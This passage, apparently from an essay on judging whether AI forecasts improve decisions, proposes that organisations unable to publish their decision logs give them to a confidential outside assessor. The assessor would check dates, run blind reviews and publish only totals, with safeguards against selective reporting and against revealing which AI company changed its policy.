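Secrecy is the hardest problem, because some of the most important users of forecasts can't publish a log. Rosenberg, for instance, can't share many details of his institute's work with AI companies or its advice to senior US national security officials. A solution could build on Eva Vivalt's suggestion that forecasters pool their non-public cases. Several organisations would give their logs to an outside assessor who had signed a confidentiality agreement. The assessor would check the dates, arrange the blind reviews and publish only totals, such as how many decisions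 the organisations logged, how many the models changed and how often reviewers preferred the result.

The organisations would have to agree at the start to submit every log entry. If a useless model changes ten choices, about five will look better than the default by luck, and an organisation that submitted only those five would appear to have a perfect record. Cases from before the log began can't meet this standard because few of them include a default choice, though the assessor could still report how many of them do.

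Forecasting organisations shouldn't be the only ones choosing or paying the assessor, since they would benefit from a favourable report. A sceptic such as Abramovitch, who has already offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement, could help design the scoring. The assessor would need a security clearance for government cases. There are so few leading AI companies that even a total across them could reveal which one had changed its policy. Combining their cases with those of foundations would better hide the company's identity, but would make it harder to learn whether forecasts help AI companies.
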